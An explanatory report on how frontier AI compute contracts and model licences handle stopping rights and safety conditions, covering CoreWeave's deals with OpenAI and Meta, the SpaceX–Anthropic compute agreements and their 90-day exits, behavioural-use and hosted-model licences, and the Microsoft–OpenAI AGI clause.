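# Mutual safety conditions in frontier AI licences and compute contracts

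## What contracts do AI companies sign with each other, and where does safety enter them?

A safety condition is a contract term that makes access to an AI model, or to the computers that train and run it, depend on a stated fact about safety. Such terms matter because the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, seldom own everything they need. They rent processors from cloud companies and sometimes from each other. They also license models to business partners and sell firms and governments access without handing over the models themselves. Any party with a contractual right to stop can affect which models exist and who uses them. In the contracts the public can read, most of these rights deal with unpaid bills, court orders and network security. Concerns about what a model might do are covered, if at all, by clauses written for those other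 purposes.

### Three kinds of deal

In a compute contract, one company, the provider, supplies another with processor capacity. The contract may be called a lease, a cloud services agreement or compute sharing. A developer, meaning a company that trains or runs a frontier model, usually depends heavily on its provider. *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown for companies that buy AI businesses, gives three reasons: suitable chips are scarce, software tuned to one provider's hardware takes real engineering work to move, and a developer that loses reserved capacity may find nothing comparable in a reasonable time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in its 2026 prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute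 goes to R&D*). It also links its recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer that buys capacity that far ahead will struggle to replace a lost data centre within a quarter.

Providers also depend on developers. SpaceX, which rents capacity to Anthropic, drew 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one customer. Its filing does not name the customer, but according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter.

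AI companies license model weights and other intellectual property, such as code or training methods. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. The licensee needs the licensor's permission and relies on it for later versions. Once the licensor has handed over a copy, it has to rely on the licensee's honesty, because it can withdraw permission and sue but cannot shut the model off. A safety condition in a weights licence is therefore enforced mostly through the law, whereas the provider in a compute contract can cut off the supply directly.

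When a seller hosts a model, it keeps the weights and the customer sends requests over the internet, so the seller can cut off a customer almost at once. One document can cover both hosted access and downloadable weights. Thinking Machines Lab hosts models and lets customers fine-tune them (adapt them by further training). Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows customers to download the weights of certain open models but not those of the company's own models. Models from outside suppliers come under separate terms between the customer and the supplier, to which Thinking Machines Lab is not a party.

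Customers who build products on a hosted model depend on its seller, but big customers have some bargaining power too. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers have no long-term commitment.

The same few companies often deal with each other in several roles. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic and are also its investors, competitors and customers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which draws on the prospectus. So a company that stops performing under one contract has to consider what the other side can do under their other contracts.

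### Conditions, promises and warranties

An invented clause helps to show what makes a condition different from other contract terms:

> The Provider shall supply the Capacity only while it holds an independent test report on the Model that is less than six months old.

This is a condition, so if the report gets too old, the provider no longer has a duty to supply, but the developer has not breached the contract and owes no damages. The report's lapse is the trigger, the event that brings the safety condition into effect.

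Suppose the drafters had written instead: "The Developer shall obtain an independent test report every six months." That is a promise. A developer that misses the date is in breach and may owe damages, but the provider generally has to keep supplying capacity unless the breach is serious enough to excuse it. Or they might have written: "The Developer warrants that it holds a current test report." That is a warranty, by which the developer vouches for a fact and answers for the loss if the fact is false. (This is American usage. English lawyers also use "condition" for a major promise whose breach lets the other party end the contract.)

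Real contracts mix the three, and a drafter can include a right to stop if a promise is broken or a warranty is false. Without that right, promises and warranties mainly lead to compensation afterwards, which is poor protection if the harm falls on people outside the contract.

Deals between AI companies already include conditions about business facts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A safety condition would depend on a test result or a safeguard instead of revenue.

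### Ways to stop, and who pays

If the report in the invented clause lapses, what the provider can do depends on its rights under the contract. Under a right of suspension, the provider can cut off the capacity until a new report arrives, but the contract survives. Under a right to terminate for cause, the provider gives notice of the failure, and the contract ends only if the developer doesn't fix it within a cure period of, say, 30 days. Under a right to terminate for convenience, the provider can end the contract after a notice period without mentioning the report. SpaceX and Anthropic each hold a right to terminate for convenience on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026).

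None of these is ideal for safety on its own. A 30-day cure period leaves a possibly dangerous model in use for 30 more days, unless a party has the right to suspend in the meantime. Termination for convenience requires no proof, so a party can act on a worry it could never establish in court. But a party can also use it to take a better offer, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason it had.

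Compute providers often insist on take-or-pay terms, which require customers to pay for agreed capacity whether or not they use it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud compute, much of it owed regardless of usage, while many of its own customers could cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Infobae, Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless the other side commits a serious breach and fails to cure it.

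This arrangement indirectly bears on safety because a developer that pauses its own training run over what the model is doing must keep paying for the processors. If it withdraws a model from sale, it also loses revenue immediately. A safety condition that also suspended the fees would shift the cost of the idle processors to the provider, which would presumably want a higher price in return.

### Where safety enters the published contracts

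Two compute contracts from CoreWeave, which rents out processors in data centres, differ considerably on the right to stop. CoreWeave has filed redacted versions of both with the US securities regulator.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, starts from a ban. CoreWeave may not suspend the service except on listed grounds:

- an order from law enforcement or a court that expressly requires it
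- a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave
- outages that both parties have agreed in advance
- events beyond the parties' control
- undisputed bills that OpenAI has left unpaid after notice

A separate schedule also provides for suspension at OpenAI's request. Fees for the suspended service stop in most cases, but they continue if the suspension is due to a legal order or regulatory demand that results solely from OpenAI's breach.

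If OpenAI or its users use the service unlawfully or violate CoreWeave's acceptable use policy (its list of forbidden uses), CoreWeave can claim indemnity, which means OpenAI covers the cost of third parties' claims. But at least under the public terms, CoreWeave has no right to terminate the contract for such use. If it learned that its machines were being used dangerously, it would have to wait for a court, a regulator or OpenAI to act.

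Meta is in a weaker position under its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, which lets CoreWeave limit or suspend the service in its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, for the security or integrity of its network and systems, or because of an official demand. Use that violates the acceptable use policy counts as a breach, and either party may terminate for a material breach that the other fails to cure, so misuse could at least in principle lead CoreWeave to terminate the contract.

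The visible main terms of neither contract make supply depend on what a model can do or how well its developer has tested it. The warranties in the OpenAI contract cover matters such as solvency, sanctions and compliance with security standards. A security clause might apply to a model that attacked CoreWeave's own network, but it would be hard to apply to a model that showed alarming skill in a laboratory test and had harmed nobody.

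The hosted-model terms come somewhat closer, since they let Thinking Machines Lab suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service "or any third party". The trigger is still the customer's conduct. The customer has no matching right and remains liable for any fees it incurs while suspended.

### Two meanings of "mutual"

People who call a safety condition "mutual" may mean that it is a symmetric right, which both parties hold on the same written terms. Or they may mean that it is mutually beneficial, so that each party expects to do better with the condition, at the agreed price, than under the same contract without it. Neither meaning implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

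CoreWeave alone has the right to suspend Meta for the sake of network security. The right can also protect Meta, whose work runs on that network and would suffer if an intruder spread through it while CoreWeave waited for permission to act. Plausibly both companies prefer the contract with the right in it, though this is an inference, because nobody outside the companies knows how either valued the clause. The words "sole discretion" reduce what Meta gains, because CoreWeave benefits from a suspension and also judges when one is allowed. OpenAI, which rents bare machines and not a full cloud service, signed a contract without that discretion.

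Thinking Machines Lab's terms let either party terminate at any time, for any reason, on written notice. If the company terminates a customer whose only product is built on a fine-tuned version of one of the company's own models, the customer normally has 30 days to export its stored data. It cannot take the underlying model's weights, so its product stops working, while the company loses one customer. The customer's own right to terminate is worth little if it has no other supplier to turn to, and it could well do better under a contract that neither side could end without a reason. The company could also demand a higher price without terminating, because the customer knows that it could. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses a right to stop, or the threat of it, to extract better terms from another that cannot easily leave.

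Sometimes the imbalance is written into the contract. CoreWeave and Meta have identically worded rights to terminate for cause. If Meta terminates, it gets back the fees it has prepaid for the remaining term, but if CoreWeave terminates, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling or re-letting the servers. Whether a condition leaves both sides better off therefore depends on who holds it, its price, and what stopping would cost each side.

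### What the public can see

Most of these contracts are secret, often because the parties agreed to this. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, even the agreement's existence is confidential. CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file the terms with the regulator, though OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse. The terms of the Meta contract are also confidential.

Securities law is the main reason any details of these contracts become public. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose its important commitments and file certain contracts, including those on which its business substantially depends. It may redact passages that are not material and that it treats as private. The redactions in the OpenAI contract cover the length of the cure period and the cap on liability, among other things. Companies can also argue that a contract need not be filed at all.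 According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX argued that it did not have to file its Anthropic agreements because of their 90-day exit. If that argument generally succeeds, contracts that are easy to leave will be among the least likely to become public.

When a contract is unavailable, a prospectus may summarise it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, is the latest version of the document that many press accounts of the company's compute deals draw on. A summary in a filing carries legal liability, so it is better evidence than an executive's remark or a report from an unnamed source. But it can still omit the definitions and exceptions that determine how a stopping right works in practice.

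Anyone can read published terms of service in full, but they may not govern the largest deals. At Thinking Machines Lab, for example, a negotiated enterprise agreement overrides the published terms wherever the two conflict. Big customers are presumably the most able to bargain for a safety condition, but their agreements are private.

The public has only summaries of most contracts between frontier AI companies. Lawyers who advise buyers of AI companies treat missing contract details as a serious gap even for people with privileged access. Mayer Brown warns that some compute commitments, such as capacity reservations and leases that have not yet begun, may not appear in standard financial statements. The firm tells buyers to obtain every material compute contract in full, including amendments, order forms and side letters, and not to rely on management's summaries.

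## What do the SpaceX–Anthropic compute contracts say about stopping?

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that the company may take back the computing capacity it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI becomes dangerous. The terms the companies have disclosed give SpaceX no such right. Once a fixed period has ended, either company can leave for any reason on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore leave over a safety concern, but only slowly, and by October 2026 amendments to the agreements had made leaving even slower.

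### The announcement and Musk's reservation

Anthropic announced on its website on 6 May 2026 that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that most large AI models run on. Anthropic did not give the deal's price, length or exit terms, as Cape Fear Advisors point out.

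The new provider, SpaceX, was also a competitor. It had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February and was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, a second data centre that the deal soon included. Musk had called Anthropic's models misanthropic that same month. After the announcement, he wrote that he had met senior people at Anthropic and that none of them had set off his "evil detector". But according to Alberto's *Elon Musk, Kingmaker*, Musk reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Claude acts in ways that endanger the world, and he himself would decide which actions those are, so the trigger is very vague.

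Neither company has disclosed a clause like this. Willison and Cape Fear Advisors reproduce the passages in which SpaceX (in May and June) and Anthropic (in October) described the terms to investors. Those passages cover fees, capacity, length and the 90-day exit, but not harm or safety. The unpublished agreements may contain more. Still, Musk's statement is weak evidence of a contractual right, because one party generally cannot add a term to a signed contract by announcing it.

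He may have meant only the ordinary exit, which does let SpaceX reclaim the compute after a wait.

### From a three-year deal to a six-month one

SpaceX had to tell investors about its deal with Anthropic because it was about to sell shares to the public. According to its registration statement, published on 20 May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its figure on the full term. Under the published terms, however, either company could cut the remaining commitment to about $3.75 billion, or three months' fees, by giving notice.

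CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* quotes Musk's posts of 28 May, in which he said that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He described the agreement as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. He also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes posts from a few days later, in which he said the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price.

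Investors had been reading a prospectus that did not mention the 180 days. In *Elon Musk’s Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, Campbell argues that SpaceX should have disclosed from the start that it had 180 days of guaranteed revenue, and notes that the company later updated the prospectus. The final version, dated 12 June, states that either party may terminate on 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period".

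Three months plus 90 days is roughly 180 days, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* also describes the deal as a six-month minimum commitment. Read literally, CNA's account of Musk's post would make the minimum nine months, with 180 days followed by another 90. The prospectus is better evidence, and it supports the shorter reading. Under the June terms, either company could have given notice from about August 2026 and ended the deal by early November.

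### What SpaceX told the regulator

On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements in full. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June. The exchange stayed confidential until after the share sale. McKenna and Usvyatsky (2026), in *Post-mortem*, date its release to 13 July.

SpaceX answered that it did not have to file the contracts, because its business did not substantially depend on them. It argued that if they ended, it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. It also argued that either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences".

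Those four words are the most useful public evidence of how stopping works under these contracts. They imply that a party can leave without owing an exit payment or having to prove a breach. Meta, by contrast, can owe CoreWeave all remaining fees after a termination.

SpaceX told the SEC that it had negotiated the termination provision for flexibility, which fits Musk's remark about needing the capacity back. It did not present the provision as a safety measure.

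In July, when people were speculating that SpaceX might end the lease, Musk promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. He pointed to his companies' record of helping competitors, for example by launching their satellites on fair terms. He could hardly keep this promise and also make full use of his reservation in May, because abruptly withdrawing the capacity over safety would hurt Anthropic badly. Neither statement appears in the disclosed terms, so it would be unwise for Anthropic to rely on the promise or for the public to rely on the reservation.

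### The October terms

Anthropic gave its own account of the deal in its 26 October filing for a share sale. It had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October. It could spend up to $120.5 billion under these agreements, whose terms run into 2029. Spending could reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither party can cancel an agreement during its initial period. These periods end in January and March 2027, after which either party can cancel on 90 days' written notice.

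| Disclosure | Monthly fee at full delivery | First chance to give notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion | Any time | 90 days after notice |
| SpaceX, 12 June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, 26 October 2026, first agreement | About $3.1 billion for both agreements together | January 2027 | Between early April and 1 May 2027 |
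| Anthropic, 26 October 2026, second agreement | (as above) | March 2027 | Between the end of May and the end of June 2027 |

The last two exit dates are ranges because Anthropic named the months in which the fixed periods end but not the days. Cape Fear Advisors give early April and the end of May, which are right if each period ends at the start of its month.

The monthly fee is about two and a half times the June figure. The headline total of $120.5 billion is a ceiling, and the commitment is much smaller. If both agreements ran at the full combined rate from the start of December to the end of June, the fees would come to $21.7 billion, less than a fifth of the ceiling, and either party could have ended both agreements by then.

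The later notice dates matter more for safety than the price does. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from August. By October, it had agreed not to give notice until January at the earliest. Its chief executive had reserved a right to reclaim the compute, but SpaceX accepted that, at least in the disclosed terms, it would have no general right to leave for months. Both sides had commercial reasons to agree, since the terms gave Anthropic a supply it could plan around and SpaceX revenue it could count on.

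SpaceX's investors would have had trouble learning the current terms from the company. In August, it told them that its cloud agreements can generally be ended on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months", which fits both the June and October terms. Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in SpaceX's filings after the June prospectus, so the current terms are known only because Anthropic also went public.

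### What a safety right would add

Suppose the agreements did contain the right that Musk described, and that it let SpaceX cut off the capacity immediately. SpaceX can already end the agreements without giving a reason, so the right would only let it stop sooner. The time saved would be whatever remains of the fixed period, plus the 90 days' notice, minus the time needed to establish that the trigger has occurred.

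If SpaceX became convinced on 1 December 2026 that Claude was doing serious harm and could use only the general exit, it would have to wait for the fixed periods to end and then give notice. It would leave the first agreement after four to five months and the second after six to seven. If it reached the same conclusion in July 2027, it would wait 90 days under either agreement. A right to stop immediately would therefore be most useful now, while the general exit is unavailable, and less useful from next spring.

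How much the 90-day wait matters depends on the danger. If SpaceX had come to distrust Anthropic's testing in general, the wait would probably change little. But a model that was helping criminals break into hospital networks could do most of its damage in the first week. The general exit is almost useless in that kind of emergency, which is also what Musk's reservation seems to have been about.

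An emergency stop without the ninety days' notice would cost SpaceX or Anthropic money, depending on whether the fees continued. Fees for ninety days are about $9.3 billion at the full rate, up from $3.75 billion at the June rate. If the fees stopped along with the supply, SpaceX would lose that sum, less whatever it earned by renting the machines to somebody else. SpaceX told the SEC that this would be easy, and if so, an emergency stop would cost it fairly little. If the fees continued, Anthropic would be paying $9.3 billion for processors it could not use. It would also lose the notice period it would otherwise have to move its work to other data centres.

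Anthropic, by contrast, can stop running a model whenever it likes. A safety right would mainly make a pause easier for it to afford, by sparing it the fees it presumably owes for idle processors during the fixed period and the notice period.

If SpaceX cut Anthropic off immediately, Anthropic could keep serving at least some Claude customers with capacity it buys from several other companies, but the loss would still be severe. SpaceX's largest customer paid it about $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic recorded $9.86 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the same quarter. If that customer is Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported, SpaceX received about half of that spending. SpaceX probably supplies a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity, because Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its long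 contracts.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

Those long contracts are much harder to stop. The blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's figures from Anthropic's draft prospectus: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage". The $252 billion total is about twice the SpaceX ceiling, and most of it is firmly committed, unlike the SpaceX money. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), SpaceX is the only supplier Anthropic names whose contract either side can end on 90 days' notice.

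A safety condition in these contracts would do far more than let Anthropic stop paying sooner. If Anthropic withdrew a model for a year because it could not make it safe, it could eventually end its SpaceX contract, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A term that suspended the fees would give it relief it cannot get any other way. The providers also seem to have little freedom to cancel. They can mostly do so only for a serious breach that has not been fixed, so a dangerous model would probably let one of them cancel only if it also put Anthropic in breach.

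The companies already make very large commitments depend on stated facts. Of the roughly $895.4 billion of commitments that Anthropic reported on 2 November, about $213.8 billion either can be terminated or is waiting on a condition, such as the supplier finding financing, buildings or regulatory approval. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. A clause that ended or suspended a commitment when a developer failed a safety test would work in much the same way, though agreeing on the test would be harder than agreeing on whether somebody has signed a lease.

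The 90-day exit in Anthropic's contract looks like SpaceX's standard term, which suggests that it had little to do with Claude. SpaceX describes its cloud contracts in general as terminable by either party, and IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the exits in SpaceX's deals with Google and with Reflection AI, another AI developer, as similar to Anthropic's. TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, relaying New York Times reporting on the Google deal, mentions only the customer's right to withdraw on 90 days' notice. It puts Google's payments at about $800 million a month, or about $2.4 billion over 90 days, under an agreement that could run until 2029.

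SpaceX had not finished building the capacity for the Anthropic and Google contracts when it sold its shares. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, note that SpaceX faced a deadline of 30 September. A provider in that position has good reason to want a short commitment, whatever it thinks of its customers' models.

### The argument over the exit in November

Anthropic amended its filing again on 10 November. Its total commitments had risen to about $900.9 billion, but the SpaceX terms were the same as in October.

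By then investors were arguing about which company would cancel first. On a podcast released on 8 November, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could cancel if compute became scarce and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two to three times the price, a case of hold-up. He expected scarcity because newly elected Democratic governors might withdraw tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Musk replied that Anthropic could cancel too, so SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap. IT之家 adds that Anthropic would gain bargaining power if its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft arrived early.

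The timing currently favours SpaceX. It can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027, whereas Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments before the end of September 2027. Much of the capacity that might replace SpaceX's will probably not be running by next spring. An emergency cut-off in early 2027 would therefore hurt Anthropic even if it were justified.

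Anthropic has its own reason to leave. It has told investors that it wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open, and Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier it drops. When reports spread that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Later in November, TechRadar quoted him as saying Anthropic had told him it would most likely want more capacity.

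Being wrong about that would cost SpaceX a lot of money. Renting out compute now brings in more than half of its revenue, and according to TechRadar, the New York Times reports that Musk has privately acknowledged that leasing the machines makes more money than using them for SpaceX's own AI. In August he reportedly renamed an engineering team's group chat "Sell compute because we can’t compete". A provider this dependent on rent may hesitate to give up $3.1 billion a month over a safety concern, particularly if it has to decide alone and the contract doesn't oblige it to act.

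## What safety conditions do model licences carry today?

In the four model licensing arrangements compared here, the licensor has many safety rights and the customer has almost none. Rights in both directions would make sense, because a licensed model may itself be dangerous, whereas a compute provider's ordinary processors are dangerous only because of what the customer runs on them. A model can cause harm because the customer misuses it or because it has a flaw that even a careful customer would miss. With mutual rights, the licensor could cut off a customer that misused the model, and the customer could demand information or stop paying if the model proved unsafe.

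| Licence | Who can stop whom | Ground | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-use licence for downloadable models (sample text) | Licensor stops licensee | A listed forbidden use | At once, without notice |
| Thinking Machines Lab's hosted-model terms | Company suspends customer; either side terminates | Suspension: risk, liability or forbidden use, among others. Termination: any reason | Suspension at once; termination on written notice |
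| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement, October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI could start a process that ended some of Microsoft's rights | An expert panel confirms artificial general intelligence | No published timetable |
| OpenAI's contract with Cursor | OpenAI ends Cursor's access | A new owner | 76 days' notice |

### Downloadable models

In 2020, a group that included researchers from IBM and Microsoft and a lawyer from K&L Gates proposed the behavioural-use licence, a copyright licence that forbids listed uses of a model. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample licence adapted from Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence. Licensees can copy, change and pass on the software free of charge, but they may not use it to spread lies or propaganda, to make people mistake a machine for a human, or to fake someone's likeness in order to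 damage their reputation. Anyone who passes the software on must include the licence, so the restrictions apply to each copy.

After a forbidden use, the licensor can terminate "without demand or notice". It can require the licensee to destroy every copy and certify the destruction in writing, and the licensor can also notify the people affected. The termination clause has no cure period, so a licensee that finds its system spreading falsehoods by accident gets no time to take the countermeasures that the list of forbidden uses requires.

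Only the licensor has termination rights. A licensee who pays nothing hardly needs them, since it can delete the software. It might well want a right to safety information, but the sample doesn't include one. The licensor supplies the software as is, and the licensee alone must judge whether it is suitable.

This licence lets a developer withdraw a model only in response to something the licensee does. If a developer learns a year after release that its model can help people make a pathogen, the developer has no right to withdraw it from licensees who have kept to the rules.

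Some of the paper's other examples come closer to a safety condition, because they base restrictions on factsheets where developers record a model's test results and limits. One image-captioning model always makes a prediction, even about objects absent from its training data. A clause based on its factsheet forbids using it to identify things for visually impaired people. Another clause confines a weather model to the north-eastern United States, where its training data came from. These clauses reflect only what the developer knew when it wrote the licence. A safety condition for frontier models would also need to respond to later tests.

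Even a clear breach may be hard to act on. The sample licence lets the licensor disable the software through instructions built into it. That may work for an ordinary program, but anyone who holds a model's weights can run them with a different program that lacks those instructions. The licensor also has to discover the breach. Contractor and colleagues suggest annual audits or regular usage reports, but concede that an independent developer may lack the money to pursue a large corporation. They still expect some deterrence, because companies' lawyers check licence terms before approving software. This would mostly restrain companies that already take licences seriously, and courts might not enforce the restrictions.

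Licensors also have a reason to leave the restrictions out. The Open Source Definition, the standard that most open-source licences follow, forbids discrimination against any field of activity, so a licence that lists forbidden uses does not meet it. A model under plain Apache 2.0 carries no safety condition. Contractor and colleagues cite research in which software projects with more permissive licences attracted more contributors, and people sometimes abandoned the more restrictive competitors. A developer that adds restrictions may therefore find that fewer people build on its model.

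### Hosted models

Besides the security grounds described earlier, Thinking Machines Lab can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy, for suspected fraud, or for use that could expose the company or anyone else to liability. It can also suspend a customer instead of terminating, and because it may terminate for any reason, it can in effect suspend for any reason.

More usefully for safety, the company can remove any of its models from the service at its sole discretion. If it discovered a dangerous capability, it could withdraw the model from all customers the same day without accusing any of them of misuse. The downloadable licence doesn't give the company this power. But the clause doesn't require the company to remove a dangerous model, and a developer with revenue at stake may prefer to wait for better evidence.

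The company accepts no liability for a customer's losses from a suspension, and promises only reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the cause is resolved. If it terminates the agreement because the customer broke the acceptable use policy, it does not have to offer the usual 30 days for exporting data.

A customer with its own safety concerns can leave at any time without an exit fee, although it forfeits any prepaid credits. But it may not learn that something is wrong, because the clauses on access, suspension and termination give it no right to see test results or incident reports, or to be warned that the company has doubts about a model. A hospital that built a triage tool on a hosted model could go on paying for months after the developer had found a serious flaw.

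Developers usually give far more notice when they retire a model for ordinary reasons. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced those retirements on 11 June, following its usual practice of giving six months' notice for generally available models. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as the originals. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text. If customers need half a year to test a replacement and adjust to a higher price, a safety withdrawal with no notice could hurt them badly. A contract could reduce the harm by guaranteeing access to an older model while the newer one is suspended.

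Published terms may be a poor guide to what large customers agree to. OpenAI writes in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, partly so that the integration "provides for safety at scale". At least some of these private contracts therefore seem to contain safety terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether those terms ever bind OpenAI, for example by requiring it to report dangerous findings to the partner.

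### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's licence to Microsoft depended in some way on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

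OpenAI's charter defines AGI too vaguely to settle a contract dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor guide to whether a system is dangerous, since a model that could design a pathogen might never earn anything.

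Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their AGI clause in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's duty to share revenue with it would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

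The new agreement also removed the feature that most resembled a safety condition, under which Microsoft would have lost its rights just as OpenAI's systems became most powerful. From October 2025, Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase is the only reference to safety in Microsoft's list of changes. It could mean that Microsoft loses access to a model if the guardrails are missing, or only that it makes a general promise to behave responsibly. Microsoft did not explain who decides which guardrails are appropriate.

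The compute thresholds are also hard to interpret. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the resulting models would be "subject to compute thresholds". Microsoft described these as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but it gave no figure and did not explain what would happen at the threshold. The thresholds make more sense as a way to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to overtake it than as a safety measure. A limit on computing power could improve safety, since it can be checked while a model is still in training, but this one covered only the period before AGI. A limit meant to contain dangerous systems would be unlikely to lapse once those systems existed.

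The AGI clause is better described as a commercial condition that used a capability threshold than as a safety condition. Reaching AGI would have changed who could sell the technology and who received the money, but it would not have required anyone to stop training, testing or selling a model. There is still a case for calling the clause a safety condition, because OpenAI's stated mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and the clause in its original form would have kept the most capable systems from a commercial partner. Safety thresholds also often refer to capability.

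The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still has lessons for safety conditions, partly because OpenAI had a financial interest in the result. Only OpenAI could declare AGI, and a verified declaration would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft. The October 2025 agreement addressed this conflict of interest by having an independent panel verify the declaration, but that arrangement lasted only six months. The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed, then amended the agreement again on 27 April.

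According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later supported this reading at the September launch of the GPT-6 Astra model, when he told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Axios, as cited in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

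The status of the other October terms is less clear. Microsoft's list of the April changes does not mention the panel, the compute thresholds, the safety guardrails or the rights to research methods, so the companies may have dropped these provisions or kept them. If Brockman's remark covers the whole agreement, the panel has nothing left to decide.

The companies have not explained why they gave up the trigger, but a possible reason is the amount of money at stake. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026. Microsoft did not separate cloud services from shared revenue in that figure. A disputed AGI declaration could still have put billions of dollars a year in doubt, whereas a fixed date and a cap leave much less room for dispute.

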